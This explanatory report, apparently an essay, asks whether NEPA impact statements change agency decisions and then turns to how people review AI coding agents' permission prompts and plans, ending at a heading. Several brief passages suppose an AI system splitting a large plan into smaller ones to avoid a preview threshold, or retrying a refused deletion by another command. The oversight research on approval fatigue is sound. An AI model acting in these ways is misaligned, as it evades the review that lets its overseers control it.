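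All eight justices who took part agreed that the railway could go ahead, but three of them gave a narrower reason. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway over the oil its trains would carry, so studying the oil's effects would have been pointless.

Sotomayor's test requires agencies to disclose whatever could change their decision, while the majority's rule lets them omit some of those effects. Suppose the minister's new transmission line would attract factories to the river valley. A preview might describe the pylons and felled trees accurately but leave out the factories because other people would build them, even though the minister might care much more about the factories.

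Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed the existing standards. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) suggests that the Court may have clarified them, modified them or announced new ones.

### The law at the end of 2026

The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations effective April 2025, a month before the railway decision. A 2024 appeals ruling, *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, had cast doubt on the Council's authority to issue binding regulations. The duties in the statute still apply, but each agency now sets its own procedures, and the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* notes that agencies have changed theirs to varying degrees.

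The House then passed the permitting bill that the Senate had approved in November 2026. EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026) reports that the bill sets deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

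The bill's supporters argued that long reviews delay power lines, mines and other infrastructure. Jones (2026), in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, reports that critics were concerned that shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm. Lavelle and Gearino (2026), in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*, report that some clean energy advocates considered faster permits crucial for replacing fossil fuels, while other environmentalists were sceptical.

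### How a statement could alter a decision

Impact statements can change decisions most directly by comparing alternatives. An official who sees the predicted effects of several options side by side may notice that a slightly more expensive one does much less damage. The 1978 regulations called this comparison the heart of the statement and required agencies to include the option of taking no action. That option may be the best choice, and it gives readers a baseline for judging the others.

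The comparison is useful only if the options differ. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, read statements for 27 water and energy projects in California. Agencies often began with ten or more alternatives but cut them to a few before publishing the draft. The remaining options might be the proposal, a small modification of it and doing nothing. Even when drafts included more options, Ulibarri and colleagues thought it was clear that only one or two had a real chance of being chosen.

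*Clouded Heart of NEPA* (2016) adds that courts often confuse alternatives with mitigation. Running the minister's transmission line along a motorway instead of through the valley would be an alternative, while planting new trees after building it through the valley would be mitigation. If a preview offered her only different amounts of tree planting, every option would still run the line through the valley.

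Outside comments can point out effects that an agency missed or underestimated. In the Methow Valley, the Forest Service kept its own estimate of the harm to deer but summarised the game department's higher one in its statement. Readers learned more about the possible harm, but the resort still got its permit.

Fear of lawsuits may encourage an agency to study a project properly or abandon a weak proposal. It may also encourage the agency to add pages that protect it in court but don't help anyone decide. The Council on Environmental Quality warned in 1997 that agencies sometimes sought such "litigation-proof" documents, which took more time and money but weren't necessarily better.

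An agency may also change because of the people it hires to write the statements. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* gives the example of a dam-building agency staffed by civil engineers. To study how its dams affect fish, the agency has to hire fisheries scientists, who probably care more about fish than the engineers do and will be there when it plans its next dam. Serge Taylor's 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think* reports that this happened at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service.

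Finally, an agency can redesign a project before it publishes anything. Only significant effects require a full statement, so an agency can save a great deal of work by reducing a project's effects. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argues that this gives agencies a strong incentive to make projects less harmful. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny report that full statements make up only 1% of roughly 50,000 NEPA decisions a year, although nearly all the research is about them. NEPA could therefore have much of its influence on projects that researchers have hardly studied.

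Early redesign isn't always good for the environment. An agency may give up useful work, such as thinning a forest to reduce fire risk, because the work would require a statement. It may also fix only the harm that its most powerful critics care about. In the early 1970s the Soil Conservation Service could agree on design changes with fish and wildlife agencies and then declare that a project had no significant impact. The public took no part in these discussions, so harm to anything other than fish and wildlife might never become known.

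An AI system that had to preview only plans above a certain size would have a similar incentive to stay below that size. It might make its plans safer, or it might divide one large plan into several small ones.

### Two water agencies in the early 1970s

The best early evidence comes from *Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews, 1976), which compared the Army Corps of Engineers with the Department of Agriculture's Soil Conservation Service. Both agencies built dams and reshaped stream channels, and justified these projects by their economic benefits.

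The Army Corps of Engineers accepted NEPA more readily than the Soil Conservation Service, even though the Service was the conservation agency. The Corps quickly made environmental quality a new planning objective, sent its field offices detailed instructions and asked for more money and staff. The Service maintained that NEPA reinforced its existing mission, and it tried to avoid the new procedures for two or three years.

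In October 1971 Andrews surveyed the heads of both agencies' field offices about NEPA's effect on their projects. Between 75% and 90% of them answered each question.

| | Army Corps of Engineers | Soil Conservation Service |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog of projects when NEPA passed | 1,000–1,200 | 1,000–1,200 |
| Impact statements by the end of 1971 | 435 | 87 |
| First NEPA lawsuit against the agency | 1970 | Late 1971 |
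| Authorised projects that NEPA affected substantively | About 6% | About 6% |
| Share of these effects that were postponements | More than 60% | About two-thirds |
| Role of pressure from outside the federal government | Behind nearly three-quarters of the effects | Behind 40% of postponements |

NEPA rarely affected projects in either agency, and when it did, the usual result was delay. The agencies had planned most of these projects before the Act existed, so NEPA may have affected later projects more often. Andrews thought this might happen, but warned that it would then be harder to separate NEPA's influence from other changes.

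Andrews concluded that public review of statements, backed by the threat of legal action, did more than anything else to make agencies carry out the Act. Opponents sued the Corps six times in the first eight months and had won at least eight cases by the end of 1971. About 27% of the Corps districts that answered the survey had faced a lawsuit, and these districts contained all the cancelled projects, 58% of the postponed projects and 35% of the projects with significant changes. Few officials attributed a significant change directly to a court ruling, so Andrews suspected that the lawsuits worked mainly by making agencies more cautious.

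These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the most damaging projects would be more likely both to attract lawsuits and to be changed. Andrews's conclusion is also weakened by the fact that the Soil Conservation Service had faced almost no lawsuits by the time of the survey, yet reported about the same rate of effects as the Corps. Lawsuits seem to better explain why the Corps wrote five times as many statements as the Service than why either agency changed its projects.

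Comments from other federal agencies had the most influence at the Soil Conservation Service, where officials cited them as a cause of 48% of postponements. Fish and wildlife agencies had been fighting the Service's work on stream channels for years, and NEPA gave them a formal opportunity to object.

The Corps also began to do different work. In three projects it proposed buying land on flood plains instead of building flood defences, and by 1974 it was spending more than a third of its study budget on urban programmes. Andrews thought NEPA had made these changes easier but had only partly caused them. The Soil Conservation Service, under the same law, hardly changed its priorities.

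### What public comments change

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), a study of 108 impact statements from a 22-year period. It found that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of cases. The reported changes were to the alternatives, mitigation plans and the agency's choice of preferred alternative.

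| What the agency changed | How often | How often the agency credited public comments |
|---|---|---|
| One or more alternatives | 78 of 108 statements (72%) | 69 of 78 (88%) |
| Mitigation plans | 45 of 108 statements (42%) | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| Its preferred alternative | 21 of 104 statements (20%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Comments reportedly changed the alternatives in 64% of cases but led to substantive changes of any kind in only 62%. Stava and colleagues also report that comments led to a new preferred alternative in 11% of cases, but 21 of 104 is 20%. With either percentage, comments often changed the listed options, but most agencies kept the one they had preferred.

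The agencies explained these changes themselves. They had good reason to credit the public, since doing so shows that they listened, and it is suspicious that they did so every time they changed a mitigation plan. Some might have made the same changes anyway after an engineer or a budget officer objected. An agency can also modify an alternative that it doesn't intend to choose, so 62% is not the share of projects that comments changed in practice.

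Ulibarri and colleagues found much less evidence of influence in their 27 California projects. They trained a program to recognise sentences about water, air, biodiversity, habitat, scenery, social and cultural effects, or climate change. They then compared how much of each draft, the public comments on it and the final statement dealt with each subject. The comments often emphasised different subjects from the draft, but the final statements did not shift towards them. None of the average changes between draft and final was distinguishable from zero.

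The program measured only how much an agency wrote about a subject, so it would show no change if an agency reversed its conclusion about an endangered fish in the same number of sentences. Ulibarri and colleagues saw no major reversals in the statements they read themselves, and doubted that such reversals were common. They also left out the appendices in which agencies reply to comments. Both studies can therefore be right. For example, an agency could change an alternative by moving a pipeline half a mile to spare a wetland, without writing more about wetlands.

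Some members of the public have more influence than others. Ulibarri and colleagues cite work by Adam Eckerd, who found in 2014 that agencies gave more than half of comments only minimal acknowledgement in the final statement. Organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive reply. A family living under the minister's transmission line might be the least likely to get one, even if it had the most to lose.

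Well over a hundred other countries have adopted some form of environmental assessment, but good evidence of how it affects decisions is scarce there too. Ulibarri and colleagues found only one study of how statements affect regulators' decisions, by Anne Merrild Hansen and others in 2013, which examined plans for an aluminium smelter in Greenland. The statement had little influence on the outcome, but the working group formed to prepare it had a good deal. This is one case, but it fits the idea that people who take part in an assessment can change a plan even if nobody else reads the statement.

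### Changing a project and stopping it

Evidence that impact statements improve projects does not show that they stop bad ones. In Stava and colleagues' sample, agencies changed their mitigation plans about twice as often as their preferred alternative. A new preferred alternative may still be a version of the same project, such as a smaller dam or a rerouted road. Andrews concluded that public review often delayed projects but rarely stopped them.

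The best-known counterexample is the Cross-Florida Barge Canal, which the Corps began building in 1964. In *NEPA Success Stories*, the first chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality recalls that the Council studied the canal and concluded that it could damage the ecology of northern Florida. President Nixon halted construction in 1971. The review clearly mattered, but the Corps did not change its mind. The Council was independent of the Corps and could take its findings to the president, who could overrule the Corps. The account comes from a collection compiled to celebrate NEPA, so it can show that a review sometimes helps stop a project, but not how often.

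Research on finished statements can miss the projects that agencies abandon. Ulibarri and colleagues included only projects that had a final statement, so their sample would have left out any project that an agency gave up after publishing a draft and reading the objections. Ideas that an official drops after an informal warning from a staff biologist are even harder for researchers to find.

### Do agencies write statements to justify decisions they have already made?

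Critics of NEPA often suspect that an agency settles on a project first and then writes a statement to defend it. A 1997 study by the Council on Environmental Quality partly supports them. Experienced supporters and critics of the Act told the Council that the process often began too late to be fully effective. Agencies sometimes consulted others only after they had in practice already decided.

The same participants were convinced that public involvement had improved the design of projects. Managers who had learned to use the process well found that it helped them discourage poor proposals. The Council concluded that NEPA was a success because it had made agencies take a hard look at the consequences of their actions. But the Council oversees the Act, so it had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Participants' opinions also cannot show what agencies would have done without the Act.

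An agency's preferred option usually stays the same between the draft and final statements, but this doesn't show whether the review affected the decision. For example, an agency planning a road through a marsh might move it to higher ground before publishing the draft because a newly hired biologist objects. Another agency might promise a senator a road along a particular route and then write a statement to justify it. In both cases the draft and final statements show the same route, although NEPA changed only the first decision.

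Ulibarri and colleagues raise the possibility that agencies may change their plans before they publish a draft. Before writing the draft, agencies ask other governments and the public which issues to study, and after decades of practice their staff can anticipate many objections. Researchers could check this by comparing the draft with the agency's earliest plans, but those plans are seldom public.

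Even complete records would not show what the agency would have done without NEPA. To find that out, researchers would need similar projects that the Act did not cover, and it has applied to the whole federal government since 1970. The alternatives have serious problems:

- Comparing decisions before and after 1970 mixes NEPA's effects with those of the laws on air pollution, water pollution and endangered species that Congress passed over the next few years, as well as with growing public concern about the environment.
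- Comparing projects that had a full statement with those that had a shorter review is unfair to NEPA, because agencies write full statements for the projects they expect to do the most harm.
- Comparing one agency with another runs into the differences that Andrews found in their size, their critics and their support in Congress.

*Effectiveness in NEPA decision making* (2019), a review of the research, found that understanding of what NEPA had achieved was still limited after 50 years and many thousands of environmental reviews. It also found that researchers rarely used theories that could predict when an environmental review would be effective. This makes ambiguous results harder to interpret. For example, if fear of lawsuits drives changes, agencies that nobody sues should make fewer of them, but Andrews's survey does not fit that prediction very well.

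The new differences between agencies' procedures may provide a better test. If some agencies stop publishing drafts and others continue, researchers can check whether projects change less often at the agencies that stopped. The comparison will still be imperfect, because those agencies may already have been the least interested in comments.

On present evidence, the critics are probably right that impact statements don't change many agencies' main choice, but the statements probably do affect the details. Most agencies keep the option they preferred in the draft, and people with long experience of the process think that some decide before they consult. But agencies also change their alternatives and mitigation plans too often for all the statements to be empty justifications. The minister should expect something similar if she first sees the grid plan when it is complete. She might win more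 replanting in the valley, but to get a different route she would probably have to be involved while the system was still comparing routes.

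## How accurate and how readable are impact statements?

Few forecasts in US impact statements have proved clearly wrong, but one large audit found that only about three in ten were clearly right. Many of the others were too vague to test. Agencies rarely check their predictions after a project is finished. The documents are also hard to use, since the main text of an average statement from the 2010s would take about 22 hours to read.

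### What the audits found

In the 1980s Culhane, Friesema and Beecher compared forecasts from 29 US environmental impact statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Culhane describes the results in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a collection of conference papers. The projects included dams, highways, nuclear facilities and a national park plan, and their statements contained 1,105 forecasts. The team looked for evidence on 239 of these, using agencies' records and 120 interviews. For 69 of the 239 forecasts, it had only interviews or documents as evidence.

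| How the forecast compared with the outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, usually because the forecast was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Somewhat inaccurate, for example too high or too low | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or a harmful effect missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Agencies overestimated change more often than they underestimated it. The actual effect was smaller than forecast in 25 cases and larger in 10. In another 18, the agency predicted an effect but no clear one appeared. Of those 43 overestimates, 20 concerned economic effects, which were often the reason for the project, so the pattern doesn't show that agencies were cautious about environmental harm.

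In one such project, the Army Corps of Engineers deepened a channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it. The Corps had justified the work mainly by the money these ships would save. It carried out the plan as described and finished in 1977, but the predicted benefit did not appear. The number of deep vessels fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25 because the power station that had received them closed.

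Agencies were better at predicting their own conduct. They mostly carried out the damage-limiting measures they had promised, and the audit rated 22 of 35 forecasts about such measures as close. The controversial forecasts, which approvers are likely to care about most, were the least accurate, and none earned the top rating.

Confidently worded predictions could also be wrong. In 1977 the Department of Housing and Urban Development assessed a planned suburb next to a police firing range in Virginia and wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets.

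The interviews revealed only three effects that agencies had failed to anticipate, two of them minor and beneficial. That is reassuring, although local informants could not report effects that nobody had noticed. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an article from the Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), likewise says that assessors rarely miss an effect entirely but often misjudge its size.

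Two British audits give different impressions of how often predictions come true. An Aberdeen University study in the Environment Canada collection examined two oil terminals, a steelworks and a reservoir. A later study, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 28 British projects.

| | Four British projects | 28 British projects |
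|---|---|---|
| Predictions identified | 791 | 865 |
| Predictions the researchers could audit | 94 (12%) | 488 (56%) |
| Predictions with a firm verdict | 77 | 488 |
| Accurate predictions, as a share of firm verdicts | 44 (57%) | 383 (79%), including "nearly accurate" ones |

The Aberdeen team could not say whether wrong predictions were usually too high or usually too low. At the steelworks, five of the six wrong predictions were too high, while at one oil terminal seven of nine were too low. The reservoir had no formal impact statement, so the team took the predictions about it mostly from parliamentary hearings. About half were accurate, a similar share to the steelworks.

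The later study's higher score may partly reflect its more generous definition of accuracy. The definition also affects the US result, which would have risen from 29% to 64% if Culhane had counted the vague but uncontradicted forecasts as accurate.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that R.C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian impact statements for a study published in 1991 and found their predictions less than 50% accurate. This figure could be the share of predictions that came true or a measure of how close the predicted amounts were to the measured ones, so it is risky to use it to rank Australian forecasters below British ones.

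### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

In another statement from 1977, the housing department assessed eight blocks of new buildings, mostly apartments, in St Paul, Minnesota. It noted that enrolment was falling and that the schools had room for any children who moved in. The local school had about 300 pupils, down from almost 600 seven years earlier. Enrolment could have kept falling or doubled without contradicting the forecast.

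Most forecasts in the US audit were similarly hard to test. About 24% included a number, 11% predicted no effect and 65% described an effect only in words. Only one of the 1,105 gave a numerical probability. For the others, readers had to infer the likelihood from words such as "will" and "could", or from the situation.

A testable forecast specifies something measurable and how much it will change, where and by when. If the energy minister reads that the new transmission line "could affect woodland in the valley", almost any outcome would fit. If she reads instead that the valley will lose between 40 and 60 hectares of woodland within two years, a loss of 90 hectares would show that the forecast was wrong. Many of the British predictions had no date, so an effect that had not yet appeared might still appear later.

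A forecast that gives a landslide a 30% chance can't be tested on its own, because it is compatible with either result. But an auditor with a hundred such forecasts could check whether about thirty of the events happened.

Peter Duinker argues in the Environment Canada collection that a wrong numerical forecast is better than a description nobody can test, because people can learn from an error only if they can detect it. His example is logging in New Brunswick, where the province made companies keep mature trees on 60% to 70% of each area where deer sheltered in winter. The companies could show that they had obeyed, but nobody had forecast deer numbers under different logging plans, so nobody knew whether the rule helped the deer.

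Culhane disagrees, arguing that Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and accept outside scrutiny, not to supply auditors with convenient data. He considers the statement about the schools sensible, and he is right, because all that mattered was whether they had spare places. Duinker's argument is stronger when the decision depends on the size of an effect, as it would if the minister were willing to lose 50 hectares of woodland but not 500.

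EIANZ reports that assessors tend not to express uncertainty about their predictions, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid being challenged.

### Why agencies rarely check their forecasts

The Aberdeen team could not audit 697 predictions. Only 19 of these were too unclear, though the team could ask the people who had written the predictions what they meant. Another 407 depended on conditions that had not occurred. Nearly all of those concerned one oil terminal, where many predictions described how spilled oil would behave in particular weather. Developers had made 184 predictions obsolete by changing the design of the project, and the team lacked data for the other 87.

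At the steelworks, design changes alone ruled out 160 of 220 predictions. The minister could have the same problem if engineers moved the transmission line after she approved it. The forecast would still describe the old route, so nobody could use it to judge the new one.

Even when someone monitors a finished project, the measurements may not show whether the predictions were accurate. Instruments near the steelworks recorded air pollution from all sources, but the predictions covered only pollution from the steelworks. To isolate a project's effect, researchers have to take measurements at places it affects and at similar places it does not, starting before construction. The Aberdeen team recommended taking at least three samples from each place every time, to distinguish a real difference from ordinary variation.

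Checking an impact statement's forecasts against what happened is expensive, and staff may leave or change their methods before the work is finished. An agency also has little incentive to pay for it, because it approves the project before anyone can know whether the forecasts were right, and later monitoring may mainly provide evidence of the agency's mistakes.

Evidence on accuracy is sparse even for effects that environmental law exists to control. Culhane's team found usable measurements for only nine biological forecasts. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, reports that scientists are usually asked to predict effects on aquatic life without testing the predictions afterwards. Earthworks' *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements* reports no known earlier systematic comparison of predicted and actual water quality at mines, in the United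 States or elsewhere.

According to *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*, follow-up programmes under Canada's 1992 assessment law must consider whether predictions were accurate and whether measures to reduce harm worked. Without such checks, forecasters can repeat the same mistake for decades. The ecologist Joanne Treweek, quoted in Canadian Consulting Engineer, thinks the lack of monitoring has greatly hampered the development of better prediction methods.

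### From 15 pages to more than 600

Soon after NEPA became law, highway departments wrote hundreds of impact statements for roads they were already developing. Most had fewer than 15 pages, and fewer than 2% had more than 85, according to figures the Council on Environmental Quality published in 1971. By the 2010s, the average statement had more than 600 pages without appendices, the Council found. In one set of recent statements, the main text averaged 661 pages and the appendices another 1,042.

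At 400 words a page and 200 words a minute, the main text would take about 22 hours to read and the appendices another 35. A determined resident could finish within the usual 45-day comment period, but few people with jobs and families would try.

Comparing later statements with the early highway ones exaggerates the growth in length somewhat, because departments wrote the early ones quickly for projects already under way. Agencies also write far fewer full statements than they used to. They completed 1,776 in 1976 and 577 in 1984. If smaller projects now avoid the full process, the remaining projects will be larger and more complicated, so the average statement will be longer even if no individual project needs a longer one.

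The process has also become slow. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) cites the Council's figures for 2010 to 2017, when agencies took an average of four and a half years to go from announcing a statement to recording a decision. The median was 3.6 years, and a quarter of the statements took more than six. Some of that time has causes other than writing the document, which may include a loss of funding or political support, or a wait for permits under other laws.

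### Lawsuits and defensive writing

An agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to write too much, because opponents can win by showing that it neglected an important subject but can hardly sue over an unnecessary chapter. Courts have never specified exactly how much analysis is enough, so the safest response is to cover every subject an opponent might raise, and most of the burden falls on readers.

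An appeals court rejected the review of the Utah oil railway despite its length, so extra pages do not guarantee that a statement will survive a legal challenge. In the same case, the Supreme Court later ordered courts to defer to agencies, which should reduce the pressure on agencies to write defensively. An AI system could also learn to write defensively if its training penalised omissions in a preview but not excessive length.

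People disagree about how serious this problem is, and they often cite very different litigation rates. Ruple and Race found that opponents had challenged about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013, and that the rate was falling. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson later found that opponents had sued over 28% of major energy and transport projects that needed a full impact statement.

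The two rates differ mainly because they cover different decisions. Roughly 95% of the decisions in Ruple and Race's total were categorical exclusions, which agencies use for types of action they have already judged to have no significant effect. Hardly anyone sues over a categorical exclusion, so including them makes the overall rate very low.

Both figures can be right. Agencies made about 51,300 NEPA decisions a year, so a rate of one in 450 means about 114 challenges a year. Agencies also published an average of 513 full statements a year, counting drafts and final versions separately, so perhaps 250 were final. If half of the 114 challenges concerned final statements, opponents challenged about 23% of them. The lower rate is the better guide to the burden on the government as a whole, and the higher rate is the better guide to a pipeline builder's risk.

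Ruple and Race also found that agencies that spent less time on their statements faced more lawsuits. They concluded that strict deadlines and page limits might increase litigation. The comparison is suggestive, but agencies do very different work. The Federal Highway Administration spends longer than average on its statements and faces about 30% as many lawsuits as would be expected from its share of all statements. The Forest Service, which must balance logging against protecting endangered species on public land, faces more than twice as many challenges as any other agency. Its opponents might sue just as often even if it spent another year on each statement.

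### Can readers understand and check a statement?

Researchers have tested consent materials on thousands of patients but have seldom tested how well citizens understand impact statements. The results of the consent trials may not apply to impact statements, which are usually much longer than consent forms. Even the longest form in Emanuel and colleagues' experiment had only 21 pages. Emanuel and colleagues found that a form can be too short as well as too long, and this may also be true of impact statements.

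Indirect evidence suggests that even specialists struggle to understand impact statements. The Aberdeen auditors had to ask the original authors what some predictions meant. Culhane's team classified each forecast by features such as its subject and the direction of the effect. When one investigator later repeated part of this work for 288 forecasts, the new classifications differed from the old ones 11.5% of the time, so trained readers sometimes disagreed about what a forecast said even when examining one at a time.

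Readers also need to know how an agency reached its conclusions. In *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, Friesema and Culhane (1976) drew on several hundred statements and found that agencies usually left out the basis for their economic calculations. Agencies also often listed possible social effects without indicating whether these would be good or bad, or how large. In one statement, the effects of a ski area on secret tribal religious sites appeared under the heading "wilderness", where a reader concerned about religion might not look.

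When an agency did show its calculations, outsiders could find its mistakes. The Forest Service overstated the demand for a proposed ski resort in California by at least 600%. It meant to exclude the people who would ski outside the region, about a third of the total, but it subtracted the capacity of existing resorts first. For example, if a region has 900 skiers, 300 of them ski elsewhere and existing resorts can take 550, then 600 skiers remain and the region needs 50 more places. Subtracting the 550 places first leaves 350 people, and removing a third of those gives a need for 233 places.

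Culhane and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, both wrote to the Forest Service about the draft. They could find the error because the draft included enough of the calculation to check. A minister who received only the final demand figure could not have known it was wrong, however clearly the agency presented it.

### The 2023 page limits

Congress added page limits and deadlines to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. A full statement may have no more than 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and the agency must normally finish it within two years. An environmental assessment, the shorter review agencies use when they are unsure whether a project needs a full statement, is limited to 75 pages and normally one year. An agency can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant, and a project's sponsor can go to court if the agency misses a deadline.

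The Council's 1978 regulations had already recommended limits of 150 pages for ordinary statements and 300 for unusually complex ones. Agencies treated these figures as advice, and the average length rose above 600 pages. The 2023 limits have the force of law, but they exclude citations and appendices, so an agency can comply by moving hundreds of pages from the main text into appendices.

That could still help readers. A minister might learn more from a clear summary of the options with the technical work in an appendix than from one continuous document. But it would not save the agency much work, and readers who stopped at the main text could miss important facts.

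Little is known yet about whether the limits have made statements easier to understand. Page counts don't measure comprehension, and a fall in completion times would be hard to attribute to the limits, because within two years the Council had also withdrawn its regulations and the Supreme Court had issued its railway ruling. Researchers could test comprehension by giving citizens statements from before and after 2023 and asking them to identify the main options, the largest predicted harms and the people likely to suffer them.

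## How well do people review what AI agents propose to do?

Impact statements are too long for most readers. An AI agent's request for approval is often a single line, but people still review it badly. In a 2026 experiment, paid testers refused about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. Users send back whole plans much more often than single commands, though probably not because they spotted a danger. Reviewers do considerably better when the screen shows an action's consequences.

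Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write software, run it and fix what fails.

### Commands and plans

Before a coding agent runs a command that could change files or reach the internet, it may show the user the command and ask for permission, which *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls step confirmation. Before a larger job, it may describe all the steps it intends to take and wait for the user to approve them, which the paper calls plan preview. These previews mainly list steps and contain little of the forecasting that the energy minister would get with the grid plan.

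A single command can be hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command, while plans and file edits tend to come with fuller explanations. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run a script called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent do whatever the script contains.

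The same work examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do to their files.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports an experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

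The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

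The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. If a tester had reviewed every command after the check, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who reviews commands the way these testers did is therefore a weak last safeguard.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention after many requests for approval. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

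Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in its product, so it had an interest in finding that manual review works poorly. The testers were also not working on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a year of her own work might read the prompts more carefully than someone paid to complete exercises in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. A fair comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the testers and the check each refused.

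Anthropic found a smaller gap in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

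### Habit and fatigue

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule that permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from companies' evidence that asking people to approve every action is "already showing strain".

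Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of agent action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, which was not a reliable difference.

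Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps developers who approve actions carelessly see more things go wrong. Developers working on systems that could physically injure someone also said they approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, which they may remember inaccurately.

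Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check.

Fatigue also makes a long record of approvals hard to interpret. An agent might infer from fifty approvals that its user is happy for it to install software, when the user stopped reading after the tenth. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference.

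### Why users reject plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Plans appear less often than command requests, are written in ordinary language, and arrive while changing course is still easy.

The rejection rate does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because it can include plans rejected for other reasons. A user may reject a safe plan because it uses a programming library she dislikes, because it changes ten files when she wanted to change one, or because reading it helped her realise that she wanted something else.

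The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that such reasons are common. It asked developers why they step in while an agent is working:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked | 51% |
| It was about to change files it should not touch | 35% |
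| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The question was about interventions in general, so the shares for rejected plans may differ. A misunderstanding can also be dangerous if it leads the agent to delete the wrong database. Still, developers mentioned direction and approach far more often than risky commands.

A reviewer who rejects a plan over a matter of taste may leave a danger in place. Suppose the minister sends back the grid plan because she dislikes prices that change every half hour. The system switches to fixed prices but keeps the same transmission line, and she approves the new plan without noticing that the construction work will cut power to a clinic with no backup generator. The record would still show that she rejected one of the two plans.

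Agents may also misunderstand why a user refused an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to delete a folder with one command might reasonably try a different command.

### Can people tell a sound plan from a flawed one?

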